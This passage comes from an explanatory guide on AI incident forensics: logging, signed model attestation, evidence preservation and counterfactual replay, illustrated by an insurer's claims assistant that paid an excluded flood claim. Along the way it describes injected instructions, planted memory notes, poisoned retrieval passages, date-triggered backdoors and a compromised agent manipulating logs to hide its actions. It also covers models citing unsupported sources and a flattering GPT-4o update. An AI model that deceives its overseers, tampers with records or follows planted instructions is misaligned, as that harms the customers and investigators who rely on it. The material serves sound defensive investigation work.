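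*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes signals at three levels: a single message, a whole transcript and a population of transcripts. In the insurer's logs, a single message might contain an injected instruction. A whole transcript might show the assistant refusing a claim and then approving it after the customer repeats the request. A population of transcripts might show that approvals of flood claims rose from 4% to 9% on the day index version 88 went live.

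That last comparison is only possible if every record includes the index version, even for claims that nobody complained about. For the same reason, customer numbers, document digests and model versions should be searchable fields rather than part of a long text.

Searching for suspicious phrases is less reliable. Dubois and colleagues used a keyword search to find transcripts in which a model had refused part of a task, but a manual check found others that the search had missed because they used different wording. A fraudster can also evade a search by rephrasing an instruction. Staff will often do better starting with actions that are hard to disguise, such as payments that contradict the policy, and then looking for what the conversations that led to them have in common.

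Memory also connects sessions. A customer's message in March might lead the assistant to save a false rule about flood cover and apply it in August. The August trace would show the assistant reading the rule, but identifying who planted it would require the March trace. For this reason, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both memory reads and writes.

### Tying a response to a model version

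A model name in a log doesn't prove which model produced a response, because the provider may have changed the model behind the name or someone may have swapped the files. Model version attestation is a signed statement that binds a response to the model and context that produced it.

In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes that the server sign a short statement after producing a response. The statement contains digests of the response, the prompt and the model's weights, along with the time, a number used only once and a sequence number. If the prompt includes the retrieved passages, its digest covers them too. Changing the response or attaching it to a different prompt would make the check fail.

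The signature is the last link in a chain. An earlier statement ties the signing key to a particular deployment of the model and refers to a signed statement about the weights, which refers to one about the training data. Quantizing the model adds another link. An auditor could in principle trace the insurer's bad payment back to the data snapshot, much as Atlas's signed records link a model back to its data.

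Sharif, the proposal's sole author, submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft is not a standard, and it expired on 2 October 2026. When writing it in March, Sharif knew of no production system that signed every response this way.

The design's digest of the weights doesn't cover the chat template, and its signed statement has no field for the template or for settings such as temperature. An altered template like those in Fogel and colleagues' experiments could make a model give wrong answers while every signature remained valid. An improved design would use a digest of the whole model artifact.

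The signature also depends on the provider's honesty, because a provider that substituted a cheaper model could still sign the expected digest. Sharif includes a field for evidence from protected hardware, which would make such a substitution harder to hide.

An investigator could also start too late to find the public key still published. Sharif recommends that providers replace signing keys at least monthly, keep each old public key published for another 30 days, and then archive it. An insurer that discovered a bad payment five months later would have to ask for the key, so it is safer to save the public key and the deployment statement with the record.

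If the insurer runs its own model, it doesn't have to wait for a standard. The server that checks the model's files at loading can sign the digests of those files, the prompt and the response, using a key that the application can't read. On a managed service, the insurer can save the provider's response ID and the reported model version. It can also send the same 50 test questions every day. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to ask the provider whether the model had changed, though not proof that it had.

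### Privacy, secrets and cost

Full capture gives an investigator the most evidence, but the logs then contain everything customers have told the assistant. For the insurer, this would include bank details, photographs of homes and sometimes medical information. An intruder who could read the logs could get this information without breaking into the claims database.

Logs can also contain passwords and keys, because a tool call may include the credential that authorises it. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among the items relevant to an incident report. The insurer should record a token's identifier, owner and permissions instead of the token itself. An investigator could then see which credential the assistant had used without the log entry giving a thief the means to make a payment.

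Inference records are fairly inexpensive to store. A service with one million requests a day and an average record of 40 KB produces 40 GB a day, or 7.2 TB over 180 days. At an assumed $25 per terabyte a month, storing that would cost $180 a month. Making the text searchable can cost more. If a search service charged $0.50 for each gigabyte it received, 40 GB a day would cost about $600 a month.

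Attachments and agents can raise these figures sharply. If 1% of requests included a 2 MB attachment, the attachments would add 20 GB a day. An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the conversation starts at 20 KB and grows by 4 KB per step, ten model calls send 380 KB, of which only 56 KB is unique. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by digest therefore reduces the volume by about 85% without losing anything.

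Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept its own copy of inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered zero-retention agreements to approved customers. Under such an agreement, the provider stores no conversations unless the law requires it. This protects privacy but may leave the provider with nothing to give an investigator.

A zero-retention agreement limits what the provider keeps, but doesn't by itself stop the insurer from keeping its own copy. If the insurer has made similar promises to its business clients, it could keep only the digests, settings and tool results for those clients' requests. If a client later produced a saved conversation, the insurer could use the digest to confirm that it was the original, but couldn't recover a conversation that nobody had saved.

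### Protecting the stored record

Four methods can reduce these risks, and they solve different problems:

| Method | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes names and secrets before storage | May remove evidence or miss a disguised secret |
| Encrypted content store | Lets only a few people read the text | Losing the key destroys the evidence |
| Selective capture | Reduces the amount of sensitive data | May discard the request that matters |
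| Tamper-evident storage | Reveals changes to old entries | Can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it |

Redaction works best before the text leaves the application. Honeycomb describes doing it in the collector, which is easier to manage centrally, but by then the text has already left the application. Programs that match known patterns will miss encoded secrets, as a plain search of the logs did at Hugging Face.

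Redaction can also hide connections between claims. If the program replaces every bank account number with "[account]", staff can no longer see that 30 claims were paid into the same account. The program should instead give each account its own code, such as "account 1184", and use it throughout. The table that links codes to real accounts then needs the same protection as the original text.

An encrypted content store keeps the full text apart from the trace. Engineers can study errors and response times without reading any claims, and investigators request access to particular conversations. The insurer could log every access and require two people to approve each request. If each customer's text has its own key, the insurer can delete that customer's data by destroying the key and its backup, which would need to be kept in a separate place.

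Selective capture means keeping full records of only some requests. The insurer could save every conversation that leads to a payment, a policy change or a memory change, and a small share of the others. OpenTelemetry lists the details that software should supply at the start of a span to help decide what to keep, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model, but none of them indicates that a payment will follow. The application should therefore hold the whole trace temporarily and decide after the request ends.

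Any sampling makes it harder to compare sessions. The insurer could keep a short entry for every request, with digests, versions and outcomes, and drop the full text only for conversations that had no lasting effect.

Tamper-evident storage often relies on a chain of digests. Each new entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. But an intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every later digest. To make this detectable, a separate service should sign the latest digest every hour and store it in an account that the application can't reach. The intruder could then rewrite at most the last hour's entries without detection.

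The insurer can combine this with deletion by having the chain cover digests of encrypted text. Destroying a customer's key then makes that customer's text unreadable but leaves the chain intact. Digests of short, unencrypted text are riskier because someone may be able to recover the text by trying every possible value. An eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly calculate the digest of each one. Adding a secret value to the text before computing the digest prevents this.

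A chain doesn't protect against an entry that was false when it was written. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to hide what it did. The gateway, the search service and the payment tool should each write their own entries under different identities, so that an intruder who takes over one component can't forge the whole trace.

### European rules and the six-month minimum

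Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (Article 26(6)) must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of these duties applies yet. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

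The insurer's claims assistant may not be a high-risk system, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the assistant handles property damage claims. The insurer would need legal advice before relying on this interpretation, especially if it later used the same system for health insurance.

Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act's articles don't prescribe log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, in which one person or agent passes a task to another. A company's log of times and errors might therefore comply with the Act but omit evidence the company needs, such as the policy wording behind a payment.

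Keeping logs for six months may also be too short. If a customer planted a false note in the assistant's memory in January and the assistant first acted on it in September, the record of the January conversation would have been deleted in July. The same problem arises with poisoned documents that sit in a retrieval store until a query retrieves them.

Different parts of the record can have different deletion dates. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing records longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions. The insurer could keep ordinary conversations for six months and those that led to payments for several years. It should keep the trace behind a memory note or a retrieved document for as long as that item is in use, plus six months.

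The insurer can keep the short entries longest because they take up little space. At 1 KB each, entries for a million requests a day come to 365 GB a year. After the full text was deleted, the insurer could still use them to find which requests had used a document that later turned out to be false. The entries would contain identities and actions, so the insurer would need a reason for keeping them and a date for deleting them.

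## Preserving evidence and working out the cause

On 19 October 2026 the insurer's staff discover that, a week earlier, the claims assistant paid $9,200 for a flood the policy excludes. They want to prevent further bad payments and find out what caused this one. These aims can conflict, because clearing the assistant's memory or restoring an older index may stop the errors but also erase the evidence of their cause.

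### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the shortest-lived evidence first, a rule called the order of volatility. For example, they copy a computer's working memory before its disks because the memory empties when the power goes off. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a nine-layer order for AI systems. The last column here applies this order to the insurer.

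| Layer, most volatile first | Contents | What the insurer can still get after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | The model's intermediate calculations | Nothing |
| Context window | The complete text that the model read | The prompt, because the application saved it |
| Traffic in transit | Requests and tool results moving between systems | Only what the application recorded |
| Host memory | The working state of the serving software | Probably nothing |
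| Serving and inference logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Whatever automatic deletion has spared |
| Retrieval store | Documents and their index | Today's version, plus the passages saved with the prompt |
| Agent traces and memory | Tool calls and the assistant's notes | The trace and the current notes |
| Checkpoints and weights | The trained model | The insurer's signed copy of its fine-tuned model |
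| Training data and lineage | The data and process behind the model | Its own claims data, but not the base model's data |

Model weights and training data last longest and may be the best evidence of poisoning, but they are often the hardest evidence for the harmed company to get because the model's developer usually keeps them. A company deploying the model can more easily get prompts and tool traffic, but only if it was already recording them when the incident happened.

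This order is a sensible default, but deletion schedules can change it. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up. Restarting it to stop an incident could therefore destroy evidence.

The insurer should therefore first suspend automatic deletion and list the date each remaining record will expire. It should also ask its provider on the first day to preserve any copies. If the provider keeps conversations for 30 days, it will delete its record of 12 October on 11 November.

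### Stopping payments without destroying evidence

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies of the model's weights and the state of the vector database (the searchable form of the retrieval store), among other evidence, before containment. The containment measures it suggests for an assistant with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A team that took these measures before making copies could lose a planted note that explained the incident.

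Copying can't always come first, though, because more money may leave while it runs. The insurer's best first move is to make the payment tool hold every payment for a person to approve. This takes effect quickly and leaves the model, the notes and the index as they were. Staff can then make copies before taking more drastic steps:

| Planned action | What it could erase | What to copy first |
|---|---|---|
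| Disable a tool | Its permissions, description and waiting requests | All three, with the tool's version |
| Clear the memory | A false note and the record of who added it | Every note and its change history |
| Rebuild the index | The suspect passage, its ID and its ranking | The index, the source documents and the embedding model's version |
| Roll back the model | The files that were running | Weights, template, adapters and settings |
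| Restart the server | Working memory and temporary logs | The temporary logs, and the memory if the team has the tools |

For each copy, the insurer records a digest, the time and the name of the person who made it. It keeps the copies in storage that the assistant can't write to. A copy of the retrieval store made on 19 October shows only what the store contained that day. To work out what it held on 12 October, staff need the passages saved in the trace and the log of changes to the documents.

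Staff should also write down each containment step as they take it. Otherwise, an investigator who later sees that someone changed the payment permissions at 09:40 may mistake the response for part of the attack.

### What each party can find out

Dehghantanha and Homayoun group investigators by their level of access. White-box access includes a model's weights and training data, grey-box access covers the system in which a company deploys the model, and black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs.

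| Investigator | Can collect | Can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Weights, checkpoints, training data and training settings, plus its own logs | Whether training data or changed weights probably contributed |
| The deploying company | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, configuration and logs | How the inputs led to the action, but not why the base model learned to respond that way |
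| An outside investigator | Inputs, outputs, timing and whatever the other two hand over | That the system behaves harmfully, but often not why |

In an invented example, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. The firm finds that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator has only transcripts and a reported version number, and the developer has since updated the model. The regulator tests a substitute and can reach only a low-confidence conclusion about the cause.

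These grades are too simple to copy into a real report. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate, so a deploying company with a good experiment may have stronger evidence than a developer with a statistical hint. The developer also has a stake in the answer, and Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Confidence should depend on the test behind each claim as well as on the investigator's access.

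The categories also overlap in practice. The insurer has its fine-tuning data and a copy of the resulting model, but cannot access the data used to train the base model. It should ask the provider for the exact version that ran on 12 October and a log of every change since. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators controlled access to the model, on site or through a special interface.

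Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

### What an agent leaves on a disk

Gruber and Hilgert tested how much of an agent's activity an investigator can recover from the computer it runs on. They installed the agent OpenClaw, which can send emails, control a browser and run commands, on a virtual machine. They performed one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. They compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted, and read the program's source code to find out where it stored data.

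Most of OpenClaw's traces were in one hidden folder, and the session transcripts were the most informative. A transcript contains the messages, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and any reasoning the model's provider returned. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so an investigator can still read it. OpenClaw also records tool calls in separate runtime logs. If a call appears in those logs but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript, but an investigator can check this only while the logs survive.

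Gruber and Hilgert sorted the traces into five groups:

| Group | Question it helps to answer | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent reach its decision? | Reasoning summaries, changes of model |
| Identity and configuration | What could the agent do? | Settings and their backups, persona files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What did it know? | Memory notes, user profile, search index |
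| Communication | Who told it what, and what could they see? | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs |

These groups also cover the AI-specific traces that other researchers found in the ChatGPT mobile app and in AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents. The AutoGen study recovered nothing on reasoning or actions, partly because its investigators did not treat them as kinds of evidence to look for. A checklist like this could prevent such omissions.

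OpenClaw didn't save the complete text that the model read at each step, so an investigator has to piece it together from files that may have changed since. Some providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning. Some labels are also misleading. When OpenClaw's main agent gives a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript marks the instruction as coming from the "user", so an investigator who read only that file could blame a person for something the main agent had decided.

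The same request can also leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, so the absence of a scheduled job doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder. Configuration files and folder layouts were consistent between runs, but the model's choice of tools and the notes it wrote varied. The study covered one version of OpenClaw on Linux and only disk data, so a memory or network capture might recover more.

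### When AI reads the logs

Investigators increasingly use a model to turn thousands of log entries into a timeline, as Hugging Face did in July. CoSAI warns that attackers can target these analysis tools too, and suggests running them in isolation. For instance, an instruction hidden in the claimant's repair estimate could mislead both the claims assistant and the model that reads the log.

A model may also give a correct answer that its evidence doesn't support. Yun, Kim and colleagues tested for this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), using 64 saved cases from a simulated bank. In one, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account named on it and cited "in-3" as its source. The log showed that the bill contained the account number. An investigator also needed a table linking each citation label to a record to establish that "in-3" meant the bill.

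The team gave the same cases to two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without that table. A separate program had already worked out the correct answers from the complete records. In 28 of the cases, the right response without the table was that the cited source couldn't be identified.

| Result in those 28 cases | Luna | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: correctly said the evidence was insufficient | 7 | 2 |
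| Without the table: named a source without support | 21 | 26 |
| Unsupported answers that happened to be right | 12 (43% of cases) | 22 (79% of cases) |
| With the table: correct and supported answers | 21 | 24 |

An evaluation that only counted right answers would have given Sonnet credit for correct guesses. Checking its answers against a second model's wouldn't reliably expose the guesses, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels answered correctly, or correctly declined to answer, in all 64 cases, both with and without the table.

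Both models ran with reasoning turned off, and newer or more carefully prompted systems might do better. Yun and colleagues removed the table deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack one.

The insurer can still adopt the underlying check by requiring each sentence in an AI-written timeline to point to a log entry and using a program to confirm that the entry exists and contains the stated value. If the assistant's reply cites "source 2" and no record shows which passage that was, the timeline should leave the source unidentified, even if it seems obvious.

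### Rebuilding the moment before the decision

Even an accurate timeline can show only that an odd passage was present when the agent made its mistake. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a claim about cause needs an experiment. The investigator restores the agent to the moment before the decision, changes only the suspected element and lets the agent continue.

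The insurer sets this up on an isolated server, using its signed copy of the model and the prompt saved in the trace. A dummy payment tool returns realistic receipts without sending money. The customer's notes must be the version from before the payment, because the current notes say "garage flood claim paid" and could influence the answer. Staff also set the clock to 12 October in case a backdoor depends on the date.

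The trace records a temperature of 0, the least random setting, but a server that processes several requests together may still give different answers to the same prompt. This is because the grouping can slightly change the rounding in its calculations. The test server should therefore handle about as much traffic as the live one, and staff need to run each version of the test many times.

A restored system can differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this in a simulation where tools failed at random. They saved the system at 24 points, restored it from exact copies and continued each run with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored run differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the system's position in its sequence of random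 numbers, and saving that position removed every difference.

Five restored copies always agreed with one another, even when all five differed from the original run. Investigators should therefore compare a replay with the original event as well as with other replays. Checking only the final result can also miss a problem, because the script's final score was the same in every case.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model on someone else's servers, but the insurer can compare approval rates. Suppose the live assistant approved 18 of 200 flood claims in the week of the bad payment. Staff replay those 200 claims on the test server without changing anything. If the test server approves only three, it lacks something the live system had, and staff need to find the difference before they use the test server to test causes.

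### Changing one element at a time

The results below are invented. In the assistant's trace, the "Flood cover, part 2" passage is missing the sentence that excludes floods. Staff replay the claim 40 times as recorded and 40 times with each change, and count how often the assistant requests the payment.

| What staff change | Payment requests in 40 replays | Payments sent by the dummy tool |
|---|---|---|
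| Nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Restore the passage's previous wording | 0 | 0 |
| Use the maker's original chat template | 11 | 11 |
| Remove the fine-tuned adapter | 14 | 14 |
| Use the previous model version | 13 | 13 |
| Require a person's approval for every payment | 12 | 0 |

All 12 errors occurred in the 40 replays with the altered passage, and none in the 40 without it. If the alteration made no difference, the chance of that split would be about 1 in 11,000. Staff should allow for the number of changes they tried, because five independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have a 23% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). But the result for the altered passage is far too strong to be explained by the number of tests.

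The rates themselves are less certain. Twelve errors in 40 replays is 30%, but the true rate with the altered passage could plausibly be from about 17% to 47%. Without the passage there were no errors in 40 replays, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. If that rate were r, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − r)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 7.2%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the insurer would need about 300 replays without an error.

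The results for the template, adapter and model version are close enough to 12 that chance could easily explain the differences. This doesn't completely rule out those elements as causes, since 40 replays may be too few to detect a drop from 30% to 20%. Comparing digests is a better way to find out whether someone replaced a file. Replays can then show whether the file, altered or not, affects the decision.

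Staff can strengthen the finding about the passage by adding the altered wording to other flood claims that the assistant normally refuses. If it approves those too, the effect isn't limited to one customer's file. They can also put the same words in the claimant's attachment instead of the policy text. A difference in the results would show that the passage's effect depends partly on where it is placed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected the same false statement far more often when it appeared to come from someone else than when it appeared as their own thought.

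Sometimes two elements cause an error only in combination. If restoring the passage and removing the adapter had each stopped the errors, staff would have needed to test all four combinations of the two. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. To divide credit among combined causes, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average each element's contribution across the possible combinations.

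### Separating a repair from a cause

Researchers use different rules to decide when a replay has found a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. Under this rule, a chance success can be counted as a repair. If an agent would succeed in 10% of reruns without any change, five replacements that have no effect still have a 41% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵). *Causal Agent Replay* runs a step again many times and measures how the pattern of outcomes changes, so its result doesn't depend on a single success.

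*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asked 13 models to identify and replace one mistaken action in each of 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop's back office. The original agent then continued five times after the replacement. As a placebo, it also continued five times after its own original action, to measure how often it would have recovered anyway.

The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. No model succeeded on five of the failures. An AI's explanation of an incident is therefore worth testing, but it shouldn't go into a report until that has been done.

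Canale and Soulis stress that a repair can work without addressing the earliest cause of a failure. In the insurer's last test, for example, requiring a person's approval stopped all 12 payments, but the assistant still requested them. The automatic payment rule allowed the loss, while the altered passage explains most or all of the wrong requests. The insurer should fix both and describe them separately in its report.

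### Finding out who changed the passage

The replays show that the altered wording affects the assistant's responses, but not how that wording got into the store. A fraudster, a careless employee or a faulty conversion program could have removed the same sentence, and the model would have responded the same way.

The document log shows that an account called policy-editor-3 saved the altered wording on 9 October at 16:20, but someone other than the account's owner may have been using it. Staff need the login record, the device and network address, and the other changes made in that session. A link between the person who made the edit and the claimant would suggest fraud. If the same sentence were also missing from 30 unrelated policies, that would suggest a formatting error.

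In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue evidence from seven stages of an AI system's life. They add a category that a technical team could easily overlook, governance and quality assurance, which includes design documents, procedures, test results, audits, user complaints, backups and version history. They recommend starting most investigations with these records, because investigators can read them with established methods and use them to date other findings. The model is often best left until last, because methods for analysing it are unreliable.

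They tried their catalogue on the US investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. By their classification, 26 of the 30 AI-related items in the public case file were governance records, such as driver training, testing procedures and audits, and the other four were records of the system in use, such as sensor data. The case shows how much of an AI investigation can concern the organisation around the model, though one case can't show that the catalogue is complete.

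For the insurer, a test report from September might show that the assistant refused all 30 flood claims it was given. A complaint dated 10 October could reveal an earlier wrong approval. The request for the 9 October edit might have been to "shorten flood section for mobile app". These records would narrow the period in which the fault began and make an accident a more likely explanation, although a dishonest editor could also have written an innocent-looking request.

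Staeves and colleagues also list usage and billing records, which may be the only evidence available when investigators can't access the model. If the insurer hadn't saved its prompts, a bill showing that one call used 9,000 more input tokens than calls for similar claims would suggest that the model had received something unusual, but wouldn't show what it was.

Proving intent from a model is harder still. Researchers can't reliably predict how a training choice will affect a model, so the model's behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone introduced a trait deliberately, as Staeves and colleagues explain. Even if the insurer had traced the payment to a backdoor with a trigger, it would still have needed records of the data, the training job and who had access to them to identify who was responsible.

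### Writing the incident report

A useful report lets a reader disagree with its conclusion without having to dispute its facts. It therefore keeps what investigators observed apart from what they inferred. The insurer's report might contain these entries:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observations | The assistant requested a $9,200 payment on 12 October, and the bank confirmed it at 10:16:40. The saved prompt contained flood wording without the exclusion. Account policy-editor-3 had saved that wording on 9 October |
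| Tests | The assistant requested payment in 12 of 40 replays with the altered wording and 0 of 40 with the previous wording |
| Inferences | The altered wording made the wrong request much more likely. The rule allowing automatic payments up to $10,000 let the money leave without review |
| Missing evidence | The digest of the model running on the managed service, and the login record for policy-editor-3 |
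| Explanations not excluded | An undiscovered change to the hosted model may also have contributed |
| Confidence | High that the wording contributed, medium that the test server matches the live system, low on whether the edit was deliberate |

Each level of confidence needs a reason and a note of what would change it. For example, if the provider later supplied a digest that didn't match the insurer's copy of the model, staff would have to repeat the replays with the model that actually ran. Each observation should also cite a preserved record and its digest so another investigator can check it.

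The full evidence should stay in a restricted file. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence a company needs to reconstruct an incident from the information it should disclose, because logs can contain customers' details and trade secrets. They also consider an attacker who targets a system to force its owner to reveal confidential information in a report. For standardised reports, they prefer broad categories to free text because free text is more likely to identify someone. A regulator or court may need more detail than the public does.

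Article 73 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, this requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, unlike the Act's logging duties, which were postponed. The duty applies only once an incident has caused harm, so a company that found a planted passage before it hurt anyone wouldn't have to report it under this article.

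Investigators must also be able to conclude that nobody attacked the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a harmful answer from a properly functioning model as the null hypothesis, the explanation that investigators test the others against. Suppose the saved passages had included the flood exclusion, every file had matched its approved digest and the estimate had contained no hidden instruction. Suppose also that the assistant had made the mistake in 6 of 400 unchanged replays, and at about the same rate whichever element staff changed. An ordinary model error would then be the best-supported finding, although staff couldn't rule out a backdoor their tests had missed.

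At that 1.5% error rate, 40 replays would contain no errors about 55% of the time, so failing to reproduce a mistake is weak evidence about its cause. Investigators also shouldn't label every case they can't solve "ordinary model error". If nobody saved the prompt or can establish which model ran, the report should give the cause as undetermined.
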